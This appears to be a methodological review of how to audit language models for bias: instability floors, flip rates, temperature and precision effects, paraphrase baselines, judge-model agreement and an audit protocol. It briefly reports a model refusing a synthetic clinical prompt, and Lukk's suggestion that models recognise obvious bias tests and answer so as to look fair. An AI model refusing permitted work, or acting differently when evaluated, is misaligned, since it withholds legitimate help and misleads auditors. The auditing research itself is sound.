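### How often a model contradicts itself

The instability floor is the share of items on which the decision changes when the auditor runs the same prompt again. If a model invites an applicant with probability p, two runs give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90%, and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

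*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor for models that make a series of linked decisions about a patient. The study ran each of 16 synthetic patient cases ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases with six decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons for the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

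The floor ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled substance. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the question may have been too vague to produce stable answers. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the other 21 account for the whole floor. Borderline cases are the most useful for detecting bias, but they probably also have the highest floors.

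Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, were at opposite ends of this range, so size did not predict the floor. The models ran at different default settings, which may explain part of the spread. An earlier measurement of the main model with four cases gave a floor of 13.6%, so an auditor also needs enough cases to estimate the floor.

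In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description and ran each version once. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but an identical rerun changed 5 of 24, so the 6 changes are not strong evidence of bias. After the model refused one of the reference prompts, they added a note to it explaining that the cases were synthetic. Because of this difference in wording and because the pilot had only four patient cases, they drew no conclusion about bias from it.

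### What more runs can and cannot reduce

The variance between runs of a single item is p(1 − p), which is half the item's floor. If f is the average floor over all items, the variance of a group average from n items with R runs each is

$$\text{Var}(Y_k) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{f/2}{nR},$$

where $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the invitation probability between items. More runs reduce only the part that contains f. With one run per item, $\sigma_I^2$ and f/2 add up to the familiar p(1 − p), where p is now the overall invitation rate.

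Suppose an audit has 100 résumés per group, an invitation rate of 50% and a floor of 8.7%. The table gives the standard error of the gap between two groups if the group marker has no effect on the model's decisions.

| Runs per prompt | Each group has its own résumés (points) | Both groups share the same résumés (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 6.4 | 0 |

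Rerunning the audit barely reduces the error when each group has its own résumés. When the groups share résumés, only the variation between runs remains. In a real audit, the marker may also affect some résumés more than others. If its effect varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, this adds a standard error of 1 point that more runs can't remove.

For a fixed number of answers, using new items estimates a group average at least as precisely as repeating runs. For example, the average of 1,000 answers has a standard error of 4.6 points if they come from 100 résumés run ten times each, and 1.6 points if they come from 1,000 résumés run once each. Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring the noise floor.

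Noise from single runs also raises the maximum disparity. If ten groups share 100 résumés and the model ignores the marker, variation between runs gives each group average an error of about 2.1 points. The expected maximum disparity is then 3.08 × 2.1, or about 6.4 points. Running every prompt ten times would reduce this expected maximum to about 2 points. If each group had its own résumés, ten runs would reduce it only from 15.4 to 14.1 points.

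### Why a real effect barely raises the flip rate

Many audits report how often decisions flip with the group marker. Suppose the model invites an applicant with probability p under one marker and p + d under another. With one run under each marker, the probability of a flip is

$$p(1-p-d) + (1-p)(p+d) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2(p+d)(1-p-d)}{2} + d^2.$$

The fraction on the right is the average of the floors under the two markers, so a shift of d in the probability raises the flip rate above the floor by only d². If changing the marker raises the probability from 45% to 55%, the floor is 49.5% under both markers, and the flip rate is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55, or 50.5%, only 1 point above the floor.

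The auditor has to measure the floor, the flip rate expected from chance alone, under both markers. If the probability rises from 80% under one marker to 90% under the other, the floors are 32% and 18%, and the flip rate between markers is 26%, 1 point above their average. An auditor who measured only the 32% floor would find a flip rate below it and might wrongly conclude that the marker had no effect.

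If the marker shifts every invitation probability by 10 points in the same direction, the signed difference between the two invitation rates changes by the full 10 points. The flip rate, however, is only 10% when the average floor, the rate at which decisions change between identical runs, is 9%. About 70 résumés would be enough to detect the signed gap with 80% power, but distinguishing the flip rate from the floor would take about 13,500 comparisons of each kind.

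McNemar's test is the standard test for a signed difference between paired yes-or-no decisions. It uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ and checks whether significantly more differ in one direction than the other. It does not require repeated runs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used it on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. With one answer per version, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p < 0.000001).

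If Arcuschin and colleagues used the usual form of the test, these figures imply that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. The implied flip rate of about 14% would not have shown which religions the model favoured.

A signed difference can also miss an effect. If a marker raises the invitation probability by 30 points for half the résumés and lowers it by 30 points for the other half, the average gap is zero, but the flip rate is 9 points above the floor, since 0.3² is 0.09. Auditors should therefore report both the signed difference and the flip rate.

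Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, used flip rates to audit 18 models that grade the work of call-centre employees. They changed details such as the employee's name, religion or past performance scores in 3,000 real transcripts. The models' overall flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. These are all within the range of floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found for clinical decisions, so each flip rate needs to be compared with a floor for the same model and task.

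Subtracting the floor from the flip rate can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model has a flip rate of 5% and a floor of 1%, and another has a flip rate of 11% and a floor of 9%. The second model changes its decision more than twice as often, but fewer of those changes are due to the marker. The excess over the floor is 4 points for the first model and 2 for the second, which corresponds to typical shifts in probability of 20 and 14 points. These estimates ignore the direction of the shifts, so they don't show how large the gap between the groups is.

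### Temperature 0 and the precision of the arithmetic

Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the floor in these tests but did not always remove it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for four models on their own computer, the floor fell to zero for three and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. For a model hosted by the company Groq, repeated answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature 0, compared with 10% at temperature 1. Vohra and Ravikiran, who ran their audit at temperature 0, also report that two of their providers added randomness they could not control.

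The probable cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each calculation, so a sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of requests a provider processes together. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and every later word may then differ.

Even where temperature 0 removes the floor, it changes what the auditor measures. An employer who uses the model at its default setting gets randomly sampled answers, whereas an auditor at temperature 0 always gets the most probable answer. Taking the majority of several answers has a similar but weaker effect. The table shows this for two groups and one résumé, assuming the model answers with one word.

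| Probability of an invitation for each group | Gap with one random answer (points) | Gap with a majority of five answers (points) | Gap at temperature 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 37 | 100 |
| 95% and 75% | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The same 20-point gap becomes total exclusion in one case and disappears in the other. Auditors should therefore use the settings the model will have in practice. Majority voting also leaves much of the noise in place. With five answers per vote, Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced their main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Only the decisions closest to an even split remained unstable.

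The precision of the arithmetic can also affect results. Zhang and Chu (*Same Model, Different People*, 2026) kept each model, the records and the decision threshold fixed and varied how the computer did the calculations. One model, with 4 billion parameters, classified people by income and employment, mortgage applications by approval, and hospital patients by risk of readmission. At full 32-bit precision, it made the same 204,204 decisions on three kinds of processor as in a 64-bit reference calculation.

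Rounding numbers before multiplying them, a common shortcut, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and the two sets overlapped only partly. It changed none of the verdicts under the tests Zhang and Chu had planned in advance. This is unsurprising, because a numerical error can change a decision only if it is larger than the distance between the person's score and the threshold.

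Reducing the precision to 8 bits changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%. This configuration also rounded the model's weights and used different software, so rounding during the calculation may not have been the only cause.

Switching a larger model, Mistral Small 3.2, to 8 bits changed the outcome of an audit by sex. Zhang and Chu had set a tolerance of 5 points for the difference between the shares of men and women that the model classified as employed. The difference fell from 5.7 points at 32-bit precision to 4.2 points at 8 bits, so the model went from failing the audit to passing it.

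The pass is weak evidence of fairer treatment. The 8-bit version classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% for the original. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the 8-bit version's classification threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, its difference was 5.4 points and the model failed again. The 95% interval for the original difference ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the original verdict was already uncertain because of sampling error. The same was true of every verdict that changed at the pass-or-fail thresholds Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed.

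One recommendation is that auditors list the acceptable numerical settings before scoring anything, and report the range of each measure across those settings separately from its sampling error. For most audits, this is mainly useful for identifying results so close to a pass mark that a change of software could change whether the model passes.

### Harmless paraphrases as a baseline

Changing a group marker also changes the text, and models react to wording changes unrelated to the group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of changing a marker with that of a harmless paraphrase. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing a sentence in each question instead changed 14.1% of them.

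A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the marker does. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the model's answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing the marker with a heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect of the marker.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions that other researchers had used to show that gender and writing style affect medical advice. They swapped or removed gender terms, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, and Yang and colleagues compared the answers on five measures. These changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of the 120 tests, all of which concerned colourful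 language.

They also compared the effect of each change with the model's variation between identical runs. The effect exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it did not significantly exceed the effect of the paraphrase. An effect larger than the variation between identical runs may therefore still be an ordinary reaction to different wording.

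The paraphrase baseline has its own weakness, because most of these measures ignore the direction in which answers change. A paraphrase may change many answers at random, while a gender swap changes just as many, all in one direction. The flip rates would be equal, even though only the swap would create a gap between men and women.

Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. In a signed analysis, however, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 38%. The model was very confident about most biographies, so this shift flipped few answers.

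The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 70 decision questions by Tamkin and colleagues. None of 14 comparisons between groups significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model. Yet the shift in favour of Black people reached 1.0 on the log-odds scale in the larger model, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. With only 70 questions and a correction for 14 comparisons, the test may have had too little power. Yang and colleagues interpret such results as effects they could not distinguish from the baseline, which is not evidence that the effects are absent. They add that some paraphrases may change a question's meaning, which would set the baseline too high.

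An auditor can also misjudge the effect of rewording by testing the new wording on only some of the items. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But that smaller test used different applications for different groups, and those with Black names had scored lower under the original wording too. After Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for this, the new wording changed the racial gap by only about 0.01 points.

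Adding relevant context changes results more than rerunning or paraphrasing does. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options, such as which group of people to save from death. Repeating the experiment unchanged moved the rates at which models chose each option by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence stating the user's preference for one group, moved them by 12 to 18 points.

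When a model follows a user's stated preference, that isn't the kind of instability the floor measures. But Blandfort and colleagues also found that in about 40% of cases where a model had shown no clear preference between two groups, a cue favouring one group had a significantly different effect from the matching cue favouring the other. A small disparity on a bare prompt may therefore grow once users add their own opinions.

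### Different tasks, different verdicts

Auditors can also ask for different kinds of output. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs. The model described a job applicant, continued a story, listed the facts of a workplace incident or wrote a personnel memo. The researchers also varied the wording, the randomness settings and the random seed, and collected 3,200 texts.

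When the results were pooled over all four types of text, the maximum disparity among the four groups was at most 6 points on every measure. The results for individual types of text varied much more. The table gives the share of texts with stereotyped keywords for whichever group had the highest share.

| Type of text | Highest group rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Job applicant description | 6.5 |
| Story continuation | 23 |
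| Workplace incident | 13 |
| Personnel memo | 4 |

An auditor who flags any group above 5% would flag all four groups based on the stories and none based on the memos. When only the random seed changed, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Changing the randomness settings had a smaller effect than changing the type of text.

These results are better evidence of variation in stereotyping than of hidden differences between groups. The highest group rate does not measure disparity, since it can be 23% when every group's rate is close to 23%. All four groups' rates exceeded 5% in the stories, so much of the contrast between stories and memos is in how often the model used stereotypes at all. To find out whether pooling concealed unequal treatment, an auditor needs the maximum disparity for each type of text.

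*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that the direction of a disparity can depend on the task. Fourteen models judged requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs from applicants whose names signalled race and gender. The models gave Asian applicants 0.05 points more than White ones when rating requests one at a time from 1 to 5, but placed them 0.067 positions lower when ranking several requests together. They rated Black applicants 0.09 points higher than White ones but ranked them neither higher nor lower.

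The models also divided $10,000 between several applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, most models gave everyone the same amount. When each applicant had a different story, which made the test less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise obvious tests for bias and respond in the way that looks fair.

Part of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute gaps of the 14 models, and chance alone can push an absolute gap above zero even when a model treats the groups the same. Equal splits contain none of this noise, but amounts that depend on different stories contain a lot. A comparison with stories paired at random with names from a single group would show how much of the $121 could be due to chance.

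The conflict between rating and ranking has not appeared in other fields. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to look for it in hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no significant reversal in any of them. When they ran Lukk's original requests through their five newer models, the estimates were in the same directions as before, but both were compatible with zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also differs from Lukk's in allowing ties in every ranking. They suggest that forced choices may explain part of the reversal. A model that has to rank equal candidates must use something to separate them, possibly their order in the list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first was worth 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects was not significant. Auditors should therefore put each group in each position equally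 often.

### When another model scores the answers

Auditors must score written answers before averaging them, and many use a judge model to do this. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used three judge models to assess whether each answer in the same set of medical advice recommended managing symptoms at home, visiting a doctor, or getting tests or seeing a specialist.

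On average, the judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found an average of 0.118. Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. Two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about tests and specialists but had a kappa of zero, because both answered "no" almost every time.

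Two judges gave opposite, statistically significant results on the same set of answers. Patients who wrote with little detail appeared to receive more advice to visit a doctor than patients who wrote carefully when one judge was used, and less when the other was. Differences by race and gender were not significant for any judge. The judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so stronger ones may agree better, but the result shows that a faulty judge can still produce a low p-value.

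A judge's errors affect a disparity in two ways. Suppose the judge misclassifies a share e of answers, whatever the group and whatever the correct label. A true rate of p then becomes

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e),$$

so every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. If the judge makes more errors for one group than for another, it can create a gap where none exists. Removing the group marker from the text before the judge reads it reduces this risk. Liu and colleagues also recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

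### A protocol for repeated audits

The following protocol draws on the recommendations of Bellibatlu and colleagues, Zhang and Chu, and Vladimirova and colleagues.

1. Before collecting data, record the model version, provider, temperature and any known numerical settings, along with the wordings, the task, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals. Use the settings that the model will have in practice.
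2. Give every group the same items under every wording, and send the prompts in random order. Otherwise, a provider's update halfway through the audit could affect some groups more than others.
3. Run every prompt at least twice. Two runs are enough to estimate an average floor over many items, but not the floor of a single item.
4. Report the flip rate next to the average floor under the two markers, separately for each type of decision. Test the signed difference as well, and include a paraphrase baseline if the markers change more than a word or two.
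5. Report the maximum disparity next to the value that chance would produce, and count how often the same group comes out worst.

Testing the same 100 résumés with each of the ten national origins in the invented audit, using five wordings and running each wording twice, would take 10,000 answers. These would cost about $4 at the average price per answer in the pain-management audit.

Suppose an auditor calculates the average for each of ten groups under each of five wordings, then counts how often each group has the lowest average. If the model treats all groups alike, the chance that some group comes last under at least three wordings is about 9%, and the chance for at least four is about 0.5%. So if a group comes last four or five times, randomness between runs is unlikely to be the reason.

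This reasoning works only if every group is tested with the same résumés, because a group given weaker résumés would keep coming last for that reason. Sharing résumés reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a group marker may happen to matter more for the chosen résumés than for others. An auditor with enough résumés can use a different shared set for each wording, to test whether the same group still comes last when both the résumés and the wording change.
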